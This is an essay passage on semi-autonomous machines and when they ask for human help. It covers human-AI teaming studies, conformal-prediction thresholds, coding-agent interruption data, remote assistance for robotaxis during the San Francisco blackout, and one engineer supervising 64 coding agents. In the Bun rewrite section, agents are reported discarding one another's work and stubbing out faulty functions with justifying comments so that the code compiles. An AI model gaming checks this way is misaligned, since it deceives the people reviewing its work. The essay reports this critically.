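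These results apply only loosely to semi-autonomous machines. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, as a farmer does when she lets the robot drive and operates the arm herself. Those combinations gained 0.22 on average, but with so few results the true effect could be a loss. The analysis also left out tasks that one party can't do without the other, such as moving a trunk that the operator can shift only while the robot braces its wheels.

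### Do stronger models change the result?

The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and can add new studies as they appear. By October 26, 2026, the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers and had almost no overlap with the earlier set.

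Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 results because most of the studies didn't test the AI alone. That shortfall is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that combinations have become worse.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This supports a clear division of labour, although experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Gains over the unaided person were also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the earlier analysis had found no significant effect of explanations.

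Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. The analysis is also limited to peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so it can include little about the strongest models of late 2026. If the earlier pattern holds, better models will make it harder for a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone, because the AI will more often be the stronger one. A person could then contribute most by doing a separate part of the work rather than checking every answer.

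### Surprise and average performance

Most of these experiments tested known difficulties rather than surprises. The table compares the five trials with robots or a brain-computer interface.

| Trial | Machine-only arm? | What went wrong | Was it unexpected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 2016 | Partly, as people chose destinations | Sensor noise and distraction | No, participants had trained with both |
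| Maze, 2019 | No | The same | No |
| University building, 2019 | No | Unmapped box, laser noise, weak signal | Partly |
| Beam assembly, 2006 | Yes | Jams, lost markers and other natural faults | Mostly not, as the operators knew the system |
| Brain-computer interface, 2025 | Not in the comparison with and without the copilot | Brain signals that were hard to read | No |

None of the five trials tested all three arms in an event that neither the designers nor the operators had prepared for. The box in the university building comes closest, but the robot's software could plan around obstacles that were not on its map, and each volunteer drove the route three times, so the box could surprise them only once. Neither of the two meta-analyses reports results separately for unexpected events.

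The trials therefore provide some evidence that mixed control can improve average performance under known difficulties, but very little about agility in the face of surprise. A system can have the higher average and still handle surprises worse. Suppose a robot alone scores 90 out of 100 on each of 95 ordinary mornings and zero on five mornings with a surprise. With an operator, it scores 85 on the ordinary mornings, because she sometimes interferes, and 60 on the other five. The robot alone has the higher average, at 85.5 against 83.75. But if a score of 50 counts as success, the robot alone succeeds on 95 mornings and the pair on all 100. An experiment with only ordinary mornings would not show any benefit from the operator.

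The beam assembly trial is the most informative about agility because it recorded both successes and time, and Alberts's measure of agility also depends on finishing in time. With no deadline, manual control was the most agile, succeeding in 96% of runs. With a deadline of ten minutes per beam, most manual runs would probably have failed, since successful ones took 12 to 15 minutes on average. The mode that let the operator step in at any time might then have been more agile than either the robots alone or manual control. This comparison applies only to the ordinary faults that occurred in those runs.

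A proper test of surprise would need either many people or many different events, because an event surprises the same person only once. Suppose the machine alone copes with 50% of surprises, and the human and machine together cope with 70%. With a separate group for each arm, the experimenter would need about 93 surprise runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, whereas the trial in the university building had 12 volunteers.

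## Whether a machine can tell when it needs help

In most of those trials, the operator was watching the machine and could judge when to step in. A farm operator with other work to do won't be watching, so the robot has to call her, and it can do that only if it detects that it has reached its limits. Even a type II system, which plans for human help, can't use that plan if it doesn't detect the trouble. In the beam assembly trial, the robots were no more reliable with one operator who helped only when they asked than they were alone.

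A machine can err by asking for help it doesn't need or by carrying on without help it does need. Suppose the farm robot needs help on 10 mornings out of 100. A cautious version calls the operator on 30 mornings, including 9 of those 10, so it makes 21 needless calls and fails to call once when it should. A bold version calls on 6 mornings, all among those 10, and fails to call on the other 4. If a needless call does 5 units of harm and a failure to call does 100, the cautious robot's errors do 205 units of harm and the bold robot's do 400. If a failure to call does only 20, the totals are 125 and 80, and the bold robot does better.

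In the example of the 100 situations, a missed call makes a needed handover less likely to succeed, because the handover never begins. Needless calls increase the number of situations lost. Designers can always reduce one error by accepting more of the other, since a robot that calls for help at every puddle never misses a needed call. To reduce both, they need a signal that is strong when the robot is in trouble and weak when it isn't.

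### Asking when the answer is worth the interruption

One approach is to ask when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the cost of interrupting the operator. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), Cohn, Maxim and colleagues proposed a way to calculate that benefit. For each possible answer, the program works out how much better its new plan would be than its current one, then averages over the answers:

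expected gain = Σ P(answer) × [value of new plan − value of current plan]

The calculation uses the answer to value both plans. It is "myopic" because it covers one question at a time and leaves out any that might follow.

Suppose the farm robot doesn't know which side of the barn door the operator wants the crates on, or whether the crates contain seed that would spoil if it drove through a shallow ford. The two sides of the door are equally likely, and a wrong guess means a loss of 1. The chance that the crates contain such seed is 10%. Spoiling it would mean a loss of 100, and taking the long way round means a loss of 20. With no further information, the robot should use the ford, because the expected loss of 10 is less than 20. Asking about the seed has a 10% chance of saving 80, so its expected gain is 8. Asking about the door has an expected gain of only 0.5. If each interruption means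 a loss of 5, the robot should ask about the seed and guess about the door.

A program that asks wherever it is most uncertain would choose the door instead. Cohn, Durfee and Singh compared these two strategies in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011). Their program had an accurate model of its world but only an estimate of what its operator wanted. It could ask what she would do in a particular situation and use the answer to revise that estimate.

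In a simulated grid of 441 squares with regions to seek or avoid, choosing questions by expected gain always gave the best first question. It also did better over most sequences of up to five questions, although in one of the four settings choosing by uncertainty was ahead at the fourth and fifth questions. When rewards far in the future counted for little, choosing by uncertainty was about as good as choosing at random, because many of its questions were about places the agent would reach too late to matter.

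Computing the expected gain is slow. In a simulated driving task, the uncertainty method evaluated a question about 200 times faster, so it found better questions when the program had less than about three seconds to choose. Cohn and colleagues then combined the two methods, using uncertainty to shortlist questions and expected gain to choose among them. For a single question, the combination matched or beat both at every time limit.

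Computer programs played the operators in these experiments, and the comparison tested which question to ask rather than whether to ask. The method also depends on which possibilities the program's model includes. The driving program considered 1,000 possible sets of preferences. If the farm robot's model doesn't include the possibility that water could spoil the crates, the expected gain from asking about seed is zero, and the robot drives into the ford without calling.

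### Learning from approvals and overrides

An operator also provides information about a machine's limits each time she approves, refuses or overrides one of its actions. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, by Basich and colleagues, describes a system that uses these reactions to choose among four levels of independence for each action: the operator performs it herself, approves it beforehand, watches and overrides it if necessary, or leaves the machine to act alone. The system learns how she is likely to react in each situation, then chooses the level with the lowest expected cost, counting her effort.

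For example, suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 3 for requesting approval, or 1 for acting under supervision plus another 10 if the operator has to override it. If she overrides it at a certain gate 10% of the time, the average penalty under supervision is 2, so the robot should go ahead while she watches. If she overrides it 30% of the time, the average is 4, so the robot should ask first. To prevent dangerous experiments, the system must get her permission before it tries a level of autonomy she hasn't yet allowed.

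Basich and colleagues tested the system on a simulated robot delivering parcels around a campus. The robot had to learn which doors it could open, and the meaning of a door's colour changed from building to building. On its first run, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. After 150 runs on the same route, it no longer asked for approval, left 12.5% of actions to a person and did the rest alone. By then, it had received about 275 reactions from the simulated operator and was using the best level of autonomy almost everywhere its route might take it. With random destinations, it needed about 375 reactions and 450 runs to come close to the best level across the whole campus.

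The "best" level here depends on the operator's opinion of the robot as well as the robot's abilities. If she wrongly believes that it can't open a door, she never lets it open that door alone. If she misses its mistakes, she could leave it with too much freedom. The robot can also misread good feedback when its sensors miss the relevant detail. Suppose it can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell the two types apart. An operator who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to be answering at random.

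The original system assumed a single, consistent operator. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a version that accounts for who is available, how busy each person is and how good the connection is. In a simulation of a drone photographing four sites, the new version learned to choose the best level of autonomy every time, while the older version did so only 78% of the time. In a simulated delivery service, the older version asked for help about twice as often. But the new version received accurate information about each operator's condition. A real system could easily detect a poor connection, but tiredness would be harder to detect.

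Both versions learn by repetition, and the proof that they eventually find the best level requires every situation to keep recurring. In the campus simulation with one fixed route, the robot never reached the best level in about 10% of situations, because it rarely or never visited them. If a flood happens only once in the robot's working life, the robot has no earlier flood to learn from.

### A threshold with a guarantee

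Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a model's unreliable confidence into a guarantee about how often it will be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Such instructions are often ambiguous. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, and the metal one could start a fire.

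A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the robot keeps every option whose probability passes a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and if more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from calibration cases for which somebody has already marked the right option. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. With N cases and an error allowance of ε, the cut-off q is the kth smallest score, where

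k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 cases and an allowance of 15%, k is 100 × 0.85, so q is the 85th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.7 and the metal bowl 0.25, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, no other option can reach 0.2, so the robot acts.

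The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. Adding the new case brings the total to 100 scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the lowest 85, in which case the right option passes the threshold.

This works even if the model's confidence is unreliable. A model that often gives the right answer a low probability gets high calibration scores, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often. In a test on a mobile robot's tasks in an office kitchen, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E. With that model, the planner would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2, but it reached the right plan equally often.

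In the kitchen, the robot using PaLM 2 reached the right plan in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%. Without help, it did so in 62%. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their combined probability reached a set total, was equally successful but asked for help in 81% of cases. Requests were frequent partly because the experimenters chose ambiguous instructions.

The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, although it had the right plan in 87%. The guarantee covers only the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so a robot could confidently choose the right bowl and still drop it. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly.

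### Newer versions

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends the method to cover a robot's physical abilities. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A model that handles images and text describes the results in words, and a calibrated threshold determines which of them might be what the user wants, from a list that also includes "none of the above". If one result passes, the robot acts. If several pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the operator to correct its movements with a hand controller, and later trains on the corrections.

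The table compares this method with two alternatives. The figures give the average share of each run in which a person had to intervene.

| Task | Calibrated threshold | Person watches and steps in | Robot asks when several copies of its controller disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Putting a block in a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Putting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

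The threshold needed the least intervention in all three tasks, though only by a small margin in the block task. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of intervention, so the figures may understate how much attention answering took. Disagreement between controllers caused many needless requests because a robot can often grasp a cup in several ways.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces requests for help by retraining the language model itself so that a single option passes the threshold more often. It reports substantially fewer requests than other training methods produce.

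A threshold can satisfy its guarantee and still be a nuisance. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) studied a robot arm doing jobs in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot. An expert marked the robot as needing help at every step where its action did not advance the task. The researchers then compared a conformal threshold with two small neural networks that tracked how the controller's uncertainty changed within and between steps.

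| Detector | Share of needed requests it made | Share of its requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% |
| Network trained on the labelled steps | 78% | 80% |
| Network trained only on whether each run succeeded | 19% | 85% |

The researchers had set the threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help, and it missed 18%. But about two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary, because the guarantee did not limit false alarms. The network trained on labelled steps was much better overall, though it needed an expert to label each step and had no guarantee. The network trained on whole runs rarely interrupted the operator unnecessarily, but it missed four-fifths of the steps where the robot needed help.

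### When a new case is unlike the old ones

The conformal guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and an unexpected event may not resemble them. Suppose the farmer calibrates her robot on 99 dry mornings, and then the track floods. Still water can look like smooth ground in a camera image, so the planner might give "drive on" a probability of 0.97. Only that option passes the threshold, and the robot drives into the water without calling her.

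The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a robot can meet it even if it always fails in rare, unusual situations. For example, a robot that chooses correctly on 90% of 95 ordinary mornings and on none of five unusual ones still meets the 85% target.

Karli and colleagues tested a milder change by moving the objects in the toy kitchen and adding some that the robot had not seen. The conformal guarantee no longer applied. The threshold still caught most of the steps that needed help, but it produced so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was close to chance. The networks also became less accurate, though the one trained on labelled steps lost the least accuracy. The threshold mostly erred by asking for help too often, which is usually the safer error, but the method does not ensure that other changes will have the same effect.

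One response is to adjust the threshold as conditions change. *ENCP* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by images and written directions, cites several versions of the method that do this. These versions generally need either information about how new cases differ from old ones or feedback as the changes happen. They are therefore better suited to gradual changes, such as a track getting muddier through the autumn, than to sudden ones, such as a track flooding overnight.

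Another reply is that some signs of trouble may be the same in very different situations. Karli and colleagues trained their networks on real runs in the toy kitchen, then tested them on simulated tasks performed by a differently trained version of the controller. The best network was nearly as accurate as one trained on those simulated tasks. This is encouraging evidence that a detector can work outside the conditions it was trained in. But it still depends on the controller becoming uncertain, which does not happen with the robot in the flood.

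The "not listed" and "none of the above" options help when the model detects that its list is inadequate, but not when it confidently picks a wrong item.

### Principles for events nobody specified

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue that engineers will never be able to specify every event in advance. People will invent new objects after a machine has left the factory. Developers skip unlikely cases to save time and money, and customers use machines in places the developers never considered. Attackers look for whatever the developers missed. The paper therefore proposes ways to prepare a machine for events its designers cannot foresee.

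One approach is to give the machine broad rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". For each machine, designers define what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means. A car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a factory yard could stop at once. This resembles safing, which also puts a machine into a safe state without diagnosing the problem.

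A machine can also investigate. If a large unknown object blocks the yard, the vehicle could look up its picture online or nudge it gently to find out whether it is an empty box. Designers may have to fit sensors or an arm that the normal job doesn't require.

A machine should also monitor its own history so that it doesn't keep repeating an action that fails. A farm robot that has turned its wheels for a minute without moving has good reason to call the operator, even if its planner estimates a 97% probability that the track is clear. This check doesn't need calibration cases that resemble the event. It compares the predicted result with the actual one, so it can catch some mistakes made with high confidence. However, it works only after the robot has started to fail, which is acceptable when wheels slip in mud but may be too late in deep water.

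Marron and colleagues also recommend that machines accept help they haven't asked for. A passer-by should be able to warn a driverless car of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to override it. Even a printed sticker identifying the machine can help a stranger report that it is stuck. Unrequested help is the most direct answer to missed requests, because it doesn't depend on the machine detecting anything. A neighbour who sees the farm robot heading for the flood could press a stop button on its side, though in open country there may be nobody nearby to do so.

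These principles are sensible but untested. They came from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a workshop for students, and the paper reports no trials. The rule about slowing down simplifies the machine's response but leaves much of the original problem unsolved, because somebody still has to define "cannot understand" in a way that software can detect.

### How often a coding agent asks

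AI agents now provide more records of help-seeking than any robot experiment can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. A "turn" here is the work the agent does from when it starts until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user.

New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate may also reflect harder tasks.

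The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also grouped the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or correct it | 32% |
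| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which is some evidence that its uncertainty reflects real difficulty. Anthropic itself warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect when it stops. Some stops also require very little self-knowledge. For example, an agent without a password usually learns this from an error message.

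The number of questions an agent asks does not show whether it asked them when it needed help. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 turns and need help in 100 of them. The first asks in exactly those 100 turns. The second asks in 100 other turns, where it could have carried on alone, and never when it needs help. Both ask the same number of questions, and both could even ask more often on hard tasks, if the second agent's needless questions were concentrated there.

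Interruptions reveal some of the cases where an agent should have asked for help but didn't. If 32% of interruptions supplied context or corrections for new and experienced users alike, such interruptions would occur in 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. The true rate of missed requests could be higher, because users don't notice every mistake, particularly when they have stopped approving each step. It could also be lower, because some users correct an agent that was about to correct itself.

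A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Many of the agent's decisions therefore never reach the user, who can easily fail to notice when the agent should have asked for help.

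The follow-up also suggests that the value of asking depends on who answers, so even an agent that recognises its limits perfectly may gain little by asking someone who doesn't know the answer. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users succeeded, with firm evidence such as passed tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, but the experts may still have differed from the novices in other ways.

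To measure how well a coding agent recognises its limits, researchers would have to examine the turns in which it did not ask for help. Independent programmers could label a random sample of these turns, as the expert did for each step of the robot arm in the toy kitchen. The researchers would also need to know what happened to the code afterwards, because a mistake that the tests miss may not show up for months. Anthropic could not see whether people later used the code or threw it away.

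## One operator for many machines, and surprises that strike together

A machine that requests help at the right moment still has to wait if the only operator is busy with another machine. Owners have good reason to accept this risk, since a farm that needs one operator per robot saves little labour. Sharing an operator works well as long as the robots need help at different times.

### Neglect time and fan-out

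Two quantities determine how many machines one operator can serve. Neglect time is how long she can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she must then spend on it before she can leave it again. Robotics researchers call the number of machines she can serve the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a farm robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of the operator's time. While it works, she can help four other robots for five minutes each, so she can manage five robots in total.

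Interaction time includes both the minutes she spends at the joystick and the time she first needs to make sense of the robot's situation, much as a driver must after taking over from a car. If this adds two minutes to each interaction, the fan-out falls from 5 to just under 4.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the robots need help in an orderly rotation. Real robots get stuck at random, sometimes two at once. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around 20 and five minutes, a standard queueing calculation shows that each of the five robots waits about six minutes on average each time it needs help, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time.

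Neglect time can also serve as a scale of autonomy for field robots, and it has the practical advantage of showing how far away the operator can be. In this illustrative version, each interaction takes five minutes:

| How long she can leave the robot | Where she can be | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | At the joystick | 1 |
| 5 minutes | In the same field | 2 |
| 1 hour | In the farmhouse | 13 |
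| 8 hours | In town | 97 |

This scale has units of measurement, unlike Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, but a robot's place on it depends on the conditions. A robot that can work alone for eight hours on dry tracks may manage only five minutes on flooded ones. If heavy rain floods every track, an operator with 97 robots can then serve only two.

### Eight hundred vehicles and ten helpers

Suppose 800 driverless vehicles share ten remote helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute. On an ordinary day, each vehicle drives for four hours between requests. The fan-out is 240/1 + 1 = 241, so the fleet keeps about three helpers busy (800/241). If the requests come at random times, all ten helpers are busy for about one minute in 400, and vehicles hardly ever wait.

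Then a disruption affects the whole area, and each vehicle needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The fan-out falls to 11, so the fleet needs about 73 helpers. The ten on duty can answer ten requests a minute, so they take 80 minutes to help all 800 vehicles. In that time, each vehicle drives for ten minutes, receives help for one and waits for 69.

At any moment, about 690 vehicles are waiting, ten are receiving help and only 100 are driving. If the requests come at random, about 440 vehicles have already stopped within ten minutes of the start of the event.

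The problems are no harder than before, since each still takes one minute to solve. If the problems only became harder, and each vehicle still drove four hours between requests, each request would have to take 24 minutes before 73 helpers were needed.

The timing of surprises matters more than their number. If every vehicle met one extra surprise at some point in the day, the 800 extra requests would occupy about half a helper on average. If all 800 arrived in the same minute, ten helpers would need 80 minutes to answer them, even if they had no other work.

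Some remedies also work much better than others:

| Change during the event | Average wait for each request |
|---|---|
| None | 69 minutes |
| Each vehicle asks after 20 minutes of driving instead of 10 | 59 minutes |
| The company doubles the number of helpers to 20 | 29 minutes |
| Helpers answer each request in 30 seconds | About 30 minutes |
| Each vehicle asks after two hours of driving | A few seconds |

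Doubling the driving time between requests barely shortens the wait, because the helpers still take 80 minutes to reach every vehicle. The queue disappears only when vehicles can drive more than about 79 minutes between requests.

The earlier example of the 100 situations treated *p*, the chance that a needed handover succeeds, as fixed. In a fleet, *p* depends on how many other machines need help. If an answer is useful only within five minutes, *p* is close to 100% on an ordinary day and close to zero during the event.

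Asking for help also causes more delay when many machines are waiting. With 690 vehicles waiting, one extra minute of a helper's time delays each by about six seconds, which adds up to 69 minutes. A planner that assigns a fixed penalty to every question, as the farm robot's did at the waterlogged track, would therefore ask too often when help is scarce.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

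The cars were already designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and then waited for the answer.

In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes how the delays developed. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

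Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is at least two minutes during which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to count stops as cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

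Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each stop, so the driving software coped with most of the junctions it met.

Even so, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA. City staff also had trouble reaching the company. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

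The blackout that affected traffic lights also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A single event can therefore make machines need more help and make that help harder to reach.

Waymo's engineers had specified how a car should respond to a dark traffic light, but they had not prepared for a large part of the fleet sending confirmation requests at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A test with one car at one dark junction would probably have missed it, because someone would have answered the request promptly.

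Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. In the 800-vehicle example, a waiting vehicle causes no further requests, but in a real traffic jam it can, so the queue may grow even faster.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts. After December, it added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed traffic lights. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the information it needs to cross intersections with fewer requests. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, a product director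 at Waymo, said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

One person's decision can now replace hundreds of separate answers. This change is sensible and resembles the most effective remedy in the table, but people no longer check some of the crossings where the software has lower confidence. Both measures are also specific to failed traffic lights, while an earthquake or a flood could leave hundreds of cars needing help with something else. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to have a much larger workforce available in emergencies. Waymo's representatives would not say when they would increase capacity.

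### Staff who advise but do not drive

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per person on duty. The number of vehicles in service per person is lower because some are always charging, parked or under repair.

At 30 seconds per answer, one person serving 43 vehicles would be busy all the time if each vehicle needed an answer about every 21 minutes. Actual requests presumably come less often, since staff need time to spare for busy periods, but outsiders cannot check this. Senator Edward J. Markey's office investigated seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

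Waymo's remote staff advise the cars rather than drive them. They respond when a car sends a request and don't watch the cars continuously. They might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path round an obstacle, which the car's software can accept or reject. Waymo does have a tool that lets some US staff prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company had used it only in training.

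Other companies set different limits on remote driving. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks do not allow it, and a truck that gets no answer from remote staff should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, though the company says this is rare.

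A remote assistant's advice can still change what a car does. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all said that their software would reject dangerous advice. This one incident shows that the software's ability to reject advice is not a complete safeguard, though it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

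Markey's office also argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Whether it does depends on what a car does when nobody answers. In a letter published with Interiano's, Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person responds. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, those cars have a soft dependence on remote staff, while a car that stays at a dark junction until somebody answers has a hard one. The total number of requests would therefore be less informative than the number of times a car could not continue without an answer.

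### One engineer and 64 agents

Software engineers now supervise many AI agents at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at peak.

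If each of those agents had needed Sumner's attention for one minute at a time, each would have had to work alone for at least 63 minutes between interactions. But he mostly supervised the process rather than individual agents. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tested the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the instructions for this cycle instead of correcting the code by hand.

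About two minutes into the full run, agents that shared the same files began to shelve or discard one another's unfinished work. This was interference as Goodrich and colleagues define it, because the agents could do less together than separately. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, some agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed such a justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

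Sumner's agents, like Waymo's cars, ran similar software, so many could have the same problem at the same time. In San Francisco, the simultaneous requests overwhelmed Waymo's staff because each car needed a separate answer. Sumner could correct many agents with one change to their instructions, much as Waymo can now inform every car in a blacked-out region at once. He also had more time to respond, because a stalled coding agent doesn't block emergency vehicles as a stalled car can.

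He could not check everything himself, because the new version added just over a million lines. Reading them all once in 11 days would have meant reading about 3,800 an hour, day and night. He compared much of the code with the original by eye, and otherwise relied on the reviewing agents and Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Once every test had passed, he checked that the tests were really running, tried the program on his own computer and merged the new code himself.

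The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all of which Sumner's team had fixed by the time of his account in July. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Both the tests and the reviewing agents had missed these faults. The agents were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have tended to overlook some of the same errors. Adding more reviewers of the same kind might therefore give less protection than adding as many independent ones.

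Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do the work by hand. His account is good evidence that one person can supervise a very large job, but the agents had an existing program to copy and tests that worked in either language, which the builders of a new program would not have. Sumner also works for Anthropic. Nobody ran the same agents without him, so we can't tell how much his supervision added.

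### Whether these arrangements are still semi-autonomous

One operator can keep some direct control over dozens of machines if each needs it rarely. Suppose a farm operator has 43 robots, and each occasionally needs five minutes of joystick control. If she does nothing else, she can give each robot five minutes every three hours and 35 minutes. If a storm blocks every track with fallen trees, all 43 robots need her at once, and the last waits three and a half hours before she can start on it.

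Waymo's remote staff have less control than this operator, because they don't choose a car's movements in normal service. Under the strict definition, their arrangement is not semi-autonomous. It is closer to supervisory control, although the staff usually respond to queries from a car rather than set its goals. Tesla's arrangement is semi-autonomous when a remote operator drives the car out of trouble and the car then continues by itself.

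Sumner's case is harder to classify. The agents wrote nearly all the code, but he directly controlled some steps, including the final merge. The arrangement just meets the strict definition if the process includes that merge, but it probably doesn't if the process is only writing the code, because he left the writing to the agents and changed their instructions instead.

There is still a case for calling all three arrangements semi-autonomous. Zilberstein's broader definition doesn't require direct control, and Waymo's cars fit it because they still need human help, as when people had to retrieve them in December 2025. The label would also remind city officials that a "driverless" fleet depends on staff, phone lines and a working network. And Johnson's team found in the hose task that the amount of human control is a poor guide to its importance.

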